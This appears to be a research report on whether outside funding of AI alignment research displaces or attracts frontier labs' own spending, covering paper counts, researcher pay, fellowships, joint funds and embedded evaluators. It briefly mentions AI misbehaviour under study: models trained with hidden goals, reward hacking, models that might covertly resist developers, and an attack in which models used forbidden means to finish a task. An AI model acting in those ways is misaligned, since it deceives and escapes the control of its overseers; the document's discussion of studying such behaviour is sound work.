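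| Studying and reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak: limits on pursuing goals could make AI agents less valuable |
| Honesty | 3 | Fairly strong: reliable answers are worth more |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Weak: a distant and uncertain pay-off |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate: helps with privacy law and prevents leaks |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Weak: could alarm the public and invite regulation |
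| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Weak: little publicity value, though it could allow wider use |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and labs have strong commercial incentives to work on three of those categories. The clearest case of alignment research paying for itself is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far better at doing what users ask.

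The human feedback category also includes far more speculative work, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that were nearly ready to use, because these produce benefits sooner and more reliably. A grant for debate research was therefore less likely to displace lab spending than the 31 papers suggest.

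Interpretability fits the profit model less well. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than commercial incentives do. A lab that wants the research for its own sake might keep paying for it even if the return were low, but it might also cut back when outsiders do the same work, as the pure theory of shared goods predicts.

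Counting papers gives a short theoretical note the same weight as an experiment costing millions of dollars in compute, and it leaves out unpublished research. Robustness research is especially likely to go unpublished, because describing a defence can help attackers get around it.

A more basic problem is that labs may publish little in a category either because they didn't want to pay for the research or because they left it to outsiders who were already doing it. Either reason could explain the labs' lack of papers on controlling untrustworthy models, because the approach was new and researchers outside the labs had developed it. If labs spend less because outsiders are already doing the research, their low spending is itself a result of crowding out.

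### What has changed since

Delaney and colleagues predicted that three areas with little existing research would stay unattractive to labs: models deliberately built to misbehave, interaction between AI systems, and safety by design. They expected labs to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The prediction about control seems to have held for at least one lab. By 2025 Google DeepMind had a "Loss of Control" team that worked on control and on alignment tests, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The prediction about misbehaving models has held up less well. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams try to discover it. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic pioneered such research and might continue it against its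 commercial interest.

No newer count uses the same categories. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta, but it includes blog posts as well as papers, so these figures do not show whether output has risen or fallen since 2024.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses or harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies accounted for six papers on problems like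 flattery, persuasion and reward hacking (in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task), compared with 16 from the universities.

Profit alone does not easily explain these gaps, because some of the neglected harms had already led to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have reason to avoid publicising faults in their own products, and that many of their researchers are more concerned with future catastrophes than with present harms. If the first explanation is right, a lab may study a problem privately because it matters to the business, and publish nothing for the same reason. An outside funder would then see a gap that does not exist inside the lab.

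Secrecy may also be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, and that the fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and DeepMind's closer involvement with products may explain its fall. If secrecy is increasing, newer paper counts would be a worse guide to lab spending than the one from 2024.

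The Hugging Face attack has probably changed labs' incentives more than anything in these counts. Delaney and colleagues thought in 2024 that research on power-seeking brought labs little reputational benefit, because the danger lay mostly in the future, and that labs would take more interest if their systems began to misbehave. A real attack on another company gives a lab direct commercial reasons to find out why its models use forbidden means to finish a task. Labs may now find it worthwhile to fund research that few of them would have paid for in 2024, so grants for that research are more likely to displace lab spending than they were then.

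### What labs leave to outsiders

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant to an outside fund, OpenAI says labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of compute, and safety work closely tied to building and releasing models. It thinks independent researchers should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit a company's plans, including some that would matter if today's main methods stopped working. It adds that in many kinds of research, labs "do not retain a comparative advantage".

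If OpenAI follows this division, grants for theory should displace little of its current spending, while grants for large experiments on frontier models would overlap with its own work. The statement is weaker evidence than a budget would be, because a company announcing a grant naturally describes the recipients' work as different from its own. The statement also doesn't show that OpenAI would neglect theory if nobody else paid for it. A company can leave work to outsiders because it sees no value in the work or because outsiders do it more cheaply. In the second case, it might pay for the work itself if the outside money disappeared.

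Funders have not always favoured the work that labs are least likely to do. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules), practical uses of interpretability, and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for funding three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Several of the favourites were close to research that labs already did, while labs had weak commercial incentives to work on the three areas with a high bar.

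That choice may still have been sensible. Suppose a dollar of robustness research does three times as much good as a dollar of theory, but displaces 50 cents of lab spending on robustness, while the theory displaces none. The robustness grant still does one and a half times as much good, unless the lab uses the freed money for something harmful. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well. Its later grant towards Tsimerman's institute suggests more interest in mathematical work.

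### Research types by likely displacement

The kinds of research below are ranked by how likely outside funding is to displace lab spending on them, starting with the most likely. The ranking is a judgement based on a lab's commercial reasons to pay for the research and how easily it could use an outsider's version.

1. **Defences for current models.** Customers want models that resist jailbreaks and avoid harmful mistakes, and a lab can often adapt a published defence at little cost. Labs also keep much of this research secret, so a funder may pay for something they already have.
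2. **Tests for dangerous or misaligned behaviour.** Regulators increasingly expect such tests, and a lab can run a published one on its own models. Outside tests can be valuable even when they replace a lab's own, because a lab has a reason to make its tests easy to pass.
3. **Training with human feedback.** Labs have the strongest commercial reason to pay for this work, but much of it depends on frontier models, large amounts of compute and details of their own training. Outsiders' results are therefore a poorer substitute.
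4. **Interpretability.** Labs already pay for a good deal of it, so some displacement is likely. But this is also the type of research in the earlier example of crowding in, so better outside methods could instead lead a lab to spend more.
5. **Studies of how models come to deceive, seek power or misbehave in groups.** Labs had weak incentives to do this in 2024, apart from Anthropic's interest in deliberately misaligned models. Displacement is probably still modest, but the Hugging Face attack has given labs more reason to pay.
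6. **Oversight of systems more capable than people.** Labs will need methods such as debate if their models outgrow human judgement, but speculative versions compete for money with techniques that improve the next product. Displacement should rise as a method comes closer to practical use.
7. **Theory and fundamentally different designs.** Mathematical guarantees and alternatives to today's main methods offer a lab little profit in the near future, and OpenAI expects outsiders to do much of the theoretical work. Grants for this research have the least lab spending to displace.

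## Does outside funding compete with labs for researchers or supply them?

Outside funding competes with labs for researchers at first and supplies them later. A foundation can pay for a new research group within weeks, but the group has to hire people who already know the field, some of whom work at labs or would soon have joined one. Foundations also pay for fellowships and courses that bring in new researchers, but a newcomer usually needs months of training before a lab will hire them and years of experience before they can lead a team.

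### Higher pay before more research

If the supply of researchers is limited, more funding raises their pay before it raises the amount of research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found this effect in US government research funding. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. When federal spending rose, their wages rose too, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research funding may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

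Companies that receive no public money also have to pay the higher wages. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, which had to pay more for electrical engineers because the government was funding research that needed them. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise in pay, so a general boom in engineering is less likely to have caused the increase.

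Suppose 1,000 people can do alignment research. The labs employ 600 of them, nonprofits and universities employ 400, and each costs $300,000 a year. Foundations then raise their yearly spending on researchers from $120 million to $180 million, while the labs keep theirs at $180 million. At the old pay, the extra $60 million would pay for 200 more researchers. The number it adds depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. Total spending on researchers has risen by a fifth, so pay rises by a factor of 1.2^(1/(1 + *e*)) and the number of researchers by a factor of 1.2^(*e*/(1 + *e*)).

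| | Elasticity of 0.2 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $349,000 | $319,000 |
| All researchers | 1,031 | 1,129 |
| Researchers at labs | 515 | 565 |
| Researchers elsewhere | 515 | 565 |

With the lower elasticity, the nonprofits and universities gain 115 researchers and the labs lose 85. The labs spend as much as before, so the crowd-out rate is zero in dollars, but it is 73 per cent in people. With the higher elasticity, the rate in people is 21 per cent.

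The labs might instead raise pay enough to keep all 600 researchers. With an elasticity of 0.2, pay would rise to about $394,000, and the labs would spend $57 million more for the same number of researchers. Judged by budgets alone, this would look like crowding in of almost a dollar for each outside dollar, even though the labs would be doing no more research.

Labs are more likely to match higher pay than the companies Goolsbee had in mind, because labs' main cost is compute. If salaries make up a fifth of what a lab spends on alignment research, a 16 per cent rise in pay raises the cost of the research by only about 3 per cent. Labs also want many of the same people for capability research, so their demand probably affects pay much more than foundations do.

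### Are there enough researchers?

Plenty of people want to enter the field, but employers say that few are good enough to hire. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research fellowship MATS, said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that hiring managers tell him they have the money and the need but find it extremely hard to hire. He estimated that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling, while the whole field was growing by about 25 per cent a year. Teams cannot keep growing that much faster than the field without taking people from one another.

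Applications to MATS, however, were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year. Kidd's explanation is that managers are already stretched, so a new employee has to be good enough to justify the extra supervision and, ideally, able to lead others soon. One person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18 people. The example's elasticity of 0.2 is therefore probably closer for research leaders, and its elasticity of 2 is probably closer for junior engineers.

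Funders also describe a shortage of people. Some years ago, Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Funders naturally notice a lack of people more than a lack of money, but hiring managers at the organisations they fund agree with them, despite having an incentive to emphasise a lack of money.

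### Bidding for staff

Kidd gave rough pay figures, without access to the labs' private data. A junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000 a year, and he guessed that mid-level and senior staff make over $1 million, even on safety teams. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offered more than $300,000 for most roles. Research scientists at FAR AI earned perhaps $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought that might since have gone up. So some nonprofits can already compete with labs for junior staff, but they have more trouble with senior staff, partly because they have no shares to offer.

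Resolution, the new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, will compete with labs for researchers and compute. Resolution says $108 million of its $160 million grant is firm, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute it needs. It pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but does not try to match lab equity. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

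If Resolution spent all of the firm part on staff costing $500,000 a year each, including overheads, it could employ about 70 people for three years. It will also spend some of the money on compute and on grants to others. Kidd estimates that the whole AI safety field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so 70 people would be about 2 to 4 per cent of it. But Resolution is looking for world-class researchers, and 70 would be a much larger share of those.

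How many researchers the labs would lose to Resolution depends on the kind of research. Resolution wants theorists as well as engineers and experimentalists. Labs have little commercial reason to employ people to work on alignment theory, so they lose no one when a theorist joins Resolution from a university. An engineer who can run experiments on language models is more likely to have turned down a job at a lab.

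Coefficient Giving is also encouraging its existing grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries to compete for top talent. Some of that money will only move people between nonprofits or raise the pay of people who would have stayed anyway. But money that keeps someone from leaving for a lab reduces the lab's supply of researchers, though the loss wouldn't appear in the lab's records because it never employed that person.

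Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which invites lab staff to found their own projects, recruits from the labs more directly. It uses a public call for founders, talent scouts, direct outreach, pitch days and a bounty for referring a successful founder.

When the lead researcher on an alignment team leaves a lab to found an organisation, the lab loses that person's work and their supervision of everyone who reported to them. The new organisation may then recruit some of the team. The lab can promote somebody, but the field's greatest shortage is of people ready for such a job. A founder who used to work on capabilities, however, takes nothing away from the lab's alignment research and adds a person to the field. Nobody has published figures on which teams Tailwind's founders come from.

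Total alignment research can rise even when a lab does less of it. Someone who leaves a lab to start a nonprofit usually keeps working on alignment, perhaps with more freedom to publish but with less compute and no access to unreleased models. A crowd-out rate based on headcount therefore measures how much the labs lose, but not whether the researchers who moved are more useful in their new jobs.

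### Training that foundations pay for

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, and around three-quarters of the newcomers stay on for a further six months to a year. Philanthropic money pays for the programme, while many of the mentors work at labs. By June 2026, MATS had trained more than 500 people. Of those who finished before 2025, 80 per cent work directly in AI safety or security and 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field, according to MATS (2026).

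The share at labs is harder to find. MATS has reported that more than 200 alumni work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that count also covers nonprofits and Britain's AI Security Institute. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, one group of mentors says people in its stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

The closest thing to a count is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which looked at 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, but did not report how many worked on the safety teams.

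These figures do set a rough upper limit on the share of alumni at labs. If 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety and more than half of those are at nonprofits, fewer than 40 per cent of all alumni can be on safety teams at labs. Adding the 4.5 per cent puts the total at labs between 4.5 and 45 per cent. The true share is probably well below 45 per cent, since some alumni work at universities, governments and other companies. The data are also limited to people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and several of the nine programmes train people for policy or journalism rather than technical research.

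A few MATS alumni go into capability research. When MATS surveyed people who had completed the programme before the winter of 2023–24, three said they worked on capabilities, and two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. For them, outside money paid for training that helped a lab build more powerful models.

Alumni job figures can overstate what training achieves, because some graduates had job offers before their course began. One example is ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, which approved about $1 million for it in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The course that ended in June 2026 attracted 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. On the last day, six of them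 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA reports that all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them because they were on the course. These figures leave out anyone who found work later.

Some evidence suggests that training brings people into the field. When MATS asked the fellows of one cohort what they would have done otherwise, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment (they could choose more than one answer). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, in which over 60 per cent named a specific fieldbuilding project among the main reasons for their choice of path. Surveys of people in the field leave out anyone who took part in a project and then went elsewhere,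 so the 60 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often fieldbuilding works.

### When a lab hires an alumnus

Labs benefit from this training without paying for it, but that alone doesn't show whether they spend less as a result. Suppose a lab has five possible alignment posts, which it values at $520,000, $470,000, $430,000, $390,000 and $350,000 a year. Each researcher is paid $300,000, and finding and training one costs another $100,000. The lab fills the three posts it values above the $400,000 total and spends $1.2 million.

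A foundation then pays for a fellowship that finds and trains the candidates, so each new employee costs the lab only $300,000. The lab now fills all five posts and spends $1.5 million. It saves $300,000 on the three people it would have hired anyway and spends $600,000 on two more. But if it valued the last two posts at only $290,000 and $250,000, it would still hire three people, and the fellowship would simply save it $300,000, reducing its spending to $900,000.

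Anthropic reports that its four-month fellowship provides each fellow with about $15,000 a month for compute, and that over 35 per cent of past fellows have gone on to work full-time at the company. That comes to roughly $170,000 of compute for each person hired, not counting stipends or mentors' time. Some of this money pays for research rather than recruitment, since most fellows also publish work that Anthropic wants. Even so, a lab that hires somebody already trained by MATS could save a significant amount compared with a junior engineer's pay.

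Anthropic's programme is also evidence that outside training has not replaced the labs' own. It began in early 2025, when MATS had been running for about three years, and has since taken more than 200 fellows. However, Anthropic might have started sooner or spent more if MATS had not existed.

The two cases in the example differ in whether the lab has posts it would fill if suitable people were cheaper or easier to find. Kidd's account of unfilled jobs and the speed at which Anthropic's team is growing both suggest that labs do have such posts. The industrial evidence also supports this, since companies spent more on research when universities trained more relevant PhD graduates. For now, training seems more likely to lead labs to do more alignment research than only to save them money. This could change if labs stopped expanding their alignment teams, because an alumnus would then take a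 job that another qualified person would have had.

The following data would help to tell the two cases apart:

| What to measure | If training only saves the lab money | If training leads the lab to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment staff at the lab | No change | Rises |
| Alignment posts left unfilled | Few to begin with | Many at first, then fewer |
| Lab spending on alignment pay | No change | Usually rises |
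| The next-best candidate for the job | Goes elsewhere | Is also hired, or did not exist |

Labs publish none of this regularly. They would also need to distinguish between alignment staff and other safety staff, and between outside hires and people who moved from capability teams.

A fellowship could answer part of the question on its own by choosing among applicants at random. Kidd has discussed doing this at MATS for a cohort of more than 100 and following them for 6 to 18 months. MATS accepts about 7 per cent of applicants, so it could probably find enough people of similar promise to divide by lottery. If 70 per cent of those admitted were later doing alignment research, compared with 50 per cent of those turned away, the fellowship would have brought 20 more people into alignment research for every 100 places.

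But a lottery would not show whether the labs had grown. If an admitted applicant got a job at Anthropic that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, the fellowship would look successful even though Anthropic's alignment team was the same size. Ruling that out also requires the labs' staff numbers, preferably by research area. If MATS suddenly trained twice as many people in interpretability but no more in other areas, a lab could check whether its interpretability team grew faster than its other teams.

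### Why competition comes first

A well-funded nonprofit can make job offers as soon as it has its grant. A MATS fellow who stays for the extension takes about nine to fifteen months to finish, and a doctoral student takes several years. So when a foundation funds new research groups and new fellowships at the same time, the groups start competing with labs for researchers well before the fellowships produce any.

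How long this lasts depends on how fast outside funding grows. In the example with 1,000 researchers, total spending of $360 million would pay for 1,200 at the old salary. The labs could get back to 600 researchers on their old budget once training had added 200 people willing to work for $300,000. If the number of researchers grew by 25 per cent a year, as Kidd estimates for the whole field, that would take about ten months. If the foundations had instead tripled their spending to $360 million, it would take more than two and a half years. If they tripled it again before then, competition would continue even though the fellowships were training new researchers as intended.

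This assumes that any trained researcher can replace any other, which is least true of the people labs need most. The median MATS fellow is 27, and few could immediately take over a team from someone who left to found a nonprofit. Kidd expects AI tools to make technical skill less scarce and, within a year or two, to make people who can manage research the most sought-after staff. Resolution already plans to spend part of its money on AI systems that do some of the theoretical work. That spending doesn't take researchers from labs, but Resolution still has to find people who can direct the systems and check their results. MATS is considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, which could help with this shortage, though it would take longer than the existing fellowship to produce results.

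## Do co-funding, shared facilities and grant conditions bring lab money in?

Joint funding brings lab money into outside research but may not raise labs' total spending on alignment. OpenAI, for example, gave $7.5 million to a British alignment fund without saying whether it cut other spending to pay for it. Agreements that put outside evaluators inside labs are more likely to raise a lab's costs, because the lab has to provide staff time and computing power. Funders could tie their money to a lab's total spending on alignment, but they would need figures that labs rarely publish.

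### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first backers included public bodies in Britain and Canada, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, along with computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

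In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined, which raised the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. In one project, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and in another, Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

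The backers have published only some of their contributions:

| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| AWS | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing power, amount not itemised |
| Microsoft | Not itemised |
| Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia | Not itemised |
| Philanthropic funders and investors | Not itemised |

OpenAI's gift is about 21 per cent of the £27 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the AWS figure but does not say whether the credits are part of the original £15 million. If the credits are part of the £27 million total, OpenAI and AWS together account for up to 39 per cent of it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports Anthropic's contribution of computing power.

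The lab money may have been a one-off payment. When OpenAI joined, the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A later notice on the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

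### Was OpenAI's gift new money?

The gift probably increased research outside the labs. OpenAI described it as paying for more projects that the institute had already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million covers about 12 projects, and 41 shortlisted proposals still received nothing, so the fund had plenty of uses for the money. The main doubt is whether another backer would have paid if OpenAI had not.

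It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's total spending on alignment rose. If the $7.5 million came out of its alignment research budget, the total stayed the same and the money moved from the company to universities and nonprofits. If it came from a public policy or communications budget, all of it was new alignment spending. The second is plausible because OpenAI has good reason to cooperate with a government whose institute tests advanced models. The gift equals 0.15 per cent of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on computing for research and development in 2024, so an offsetting cut could easily go unnoticed even if OpenAI fully disclosed its research spending.

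The kind of research the fund supports is less likely to directly replace OpenAI's own. OpenAI expects outsiders to do much of the conceptual and theoretical work, and many of the 60 projects are in mathematics, economics and learning theory. A vice-president of the company said its support "complements our internal alignment work". She probably meant only that the two cover different topics. The first grants are too recent to show whether they make OpenAI's own research more valuable to the company.

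Each pound from the other backers crowded in at most about 26 pence from OpenAI (£5.6 million divided by £21.4 million). The figure is that high only if the whole gift was new spending on alignment, OpenAI gave it because the others had set up the fund, and the fund's research doesn't later replace any of the company's own. If OpenAI moved the money from its own alignment research, the figure is zero.

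The fund may have attracted the gift by making it easy to give well. A lab that wants to support outside research on its own has to advertise, read hundreds of applications and find reviewers. The institute had already done this, and OpenAI mentioned the ready list of reviewed proposals as a reason for choosing the fund. But a lab that gives mainly for its reputation has little reason to give much more than it takes to be listed as a backer.

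### The biosecurity laboratory and the price of credits

A much larger joint project, the AI Biosecurity Lab, is outside alignment. The British government announced it on 24 October 2026 as an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

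On these figures, each public pound attracted £2 from the labs. But the labs' share is not cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. A credit is an allowance to use a company's service without paying. Companies usually value credits at list price, the amount a customer would pay, but providing the service normally costs them less. The announcement also gave no period over which the government would spend its £100 million.

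No lab has published what it costs to serve £1 of model use. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, including research, so the computing needed to serve customers must have cost less than 58p per £1 of revenue on average. The table shows what £100 million of credits would cost a lab in different circumstances, based on an illustrative serving cost of 40p per £1 of use.

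| Circumstances | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|
| Recipients use all the credits and would not have bought the service | £40 million |
| The same, but recipients use only 60 per cent of the credits | £24 million |
| Recipients use all the credits and would have paid for a quarter of that use | £55 million |
| Recipients use all the credits, and the lab has to turn away paying customers to serve them | £100 million |

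In the third row, the lab loses £25 million in sales and spends £30 million serving the rest. The last row is possible when chips are scarce, because the list price is then close to the true cost. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute that quarter, so it may have had little spare capacity, but the shortage may be over by the time the biosecurity laboratory uses its credits.

If the labs' £200 million of support costs them 40 per cent of its stated value, the government's £100 million has attracted £80 million of lab spending instead of £200 million. Some of that spending may not be new. Part of OpenAI's contribution comes through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, which could have offered similar access to other biosecurity researchers. If half the support would have gone to such work anyway, the labs' spending has increased by £40 million.

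The value to the recipient can also differ from the list price. A laboratory that needs more biologists would gladly swap £1 million of credits for much less in cash. But it may be unable to buy access to a restricted model at any price, so that access could be worth more to it than it costs the AI lab to provide.

Companies also gain when credits introduce researchers to their products. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own service, Tinker, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company's own Inkling models are open-weight, so it could also learn how to make them safer. The chipmaker Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing to British academic research on AI safety and security, at $50 million a year, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges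 $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). At face value, the pledge is almost seven times the Alignment Project's total, but it may cost Nvidia much less than $250 million and give many researchers experience with its hardware.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Outside evaluators test a lab's models or check its safety practices. They save the lab money if they run tests it would otherwise have run itself. If they check the lab's own tests, the lab has to keep running those tests and also provide staff, documents and access.

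Anthropic and OpenAI both made new agreements with evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. The six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations.

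| Evaluator | Lab | Main task | Likely effect on the lab's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks of its models and research | Adds to it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly resist their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Mostly adds to it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Adds to it |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour that existing tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Mostly adds to it |
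| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training and help to fix problems | Could replace some of it |

The last column is a judgement based on the tasks. Transluce's work is the clearest case of outside work that depends on the lab's own. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices to assess how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If OpenAI cut back those tests because Transluce was coming, Transluce would have less to review and could tell the public what was missing.

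Goodfire's work is more like a service to OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which suggests that OpenAI sees outside interpretability research as a possible substitute for expanding its own. But if OpenAI pays for the work, it is lab spending through a contractor, and no outside money has displaced lab money.

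The staff time a lab provides can be substantial. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years. If OpenAI's employees spend one hour answering questions and preparing data for every two hours the evaluators work, that would take one person-year. OpenAI's spending rises if it hires someone to make up for that time, but if its alignment researchers do the work on top of their existing jobs, its spending stays the same and it does less research of its own. OpenAI is also providing the computing power for Apollo's tests.

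#### Do the findings oblige a lab to act?

Evaluators can cause much more spending if they find a problem the lab then has to fix. Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, so OpenAI might have to explain in public why it hadn't fixed a serious fault. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

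METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from inside Anthropic, shows how much such limits can matter. It gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Without that evidence, readers find it harder to judge whether Anthropic is doing enough, which weakens the pressure on the company to spend more.

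Critics doubt that evaluators can put much pressure on the labs. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has close social ties to Anthropic's staff and too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the company's new safety programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Narrower access saves the lab staff time and makes a damaging finding less likely.

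Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his promise to let evaluators in as part of a push to "redouble efforts" on the company's own safety and alignment work. So Anthropic at least says it will not use evaluators to save money. But the promise to redouble efforts includes no figure, and Anthropic's rapid growth would probably raise its safety budget even without METR.

#### When replacing lab money is the aim

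Some crowding out is desirable for evaluations, because an evaluator that relies on a lab's fees has a reason not to upset the lab. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. If a foundation took over a $10 million fee, Anthropic would spend $10 million less and the amount of evaluation would not change. The crowd-out rate would be 100 per cent, but the evaluator would no longer depend on Anthropic for that money.

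Government institutes do similar work with public money. Britain has backed its AI Security Institute with £360 million, while the American counterpart was to get about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British institute is due to receive another £120 million under the package that included the biosecurity laboratory. Its tests could let a lab drop similar ones, especially if customers and regulators trust the institute's results more than the lab's own. The tests are less likely to displace lab spending when they use classified information the lab lacks, or when they reveal dangers the lab must then address.

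### A match for what a lab gives

With a one-to-one match, a foundation adds a dollar for every dollar that somebody else gives. Suppose a lab would otherwise spend $50 million on alignment research, all of it in-house. A foundation then offers to match up to $10 million in gifts to a fund for outside research, and the lab gives the full $10 million. The table shows what could happen, in millions of dollars:

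| | Gift is fully additional | Gift is partly additional | Gift is not additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's gift to the fund | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lab's in-house alignment research | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| Lab's total alignment spending | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Foundation's match | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All alignment spending | 70 | 64 | 60 |
| Crowd-out rate | −100% | −40% | 0% |

In the first case, the lab takes the $10 million from product development or marketing. In the second, $6 million of the $10 million comes from the lab's own alignment research, and in the third, all of it does. The fund receives $20 million in all three cases, and the foundation and the lab could announce it in the same words.

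The effect of the match also depends on what the foundation would otherwise have done with its $10 million. If it would have given the money to the fund anyway, and the lab would still have spent $50 million, total spending would have been $60 million without the match. In that case, the match adds $10 million, $4 million or nothing.

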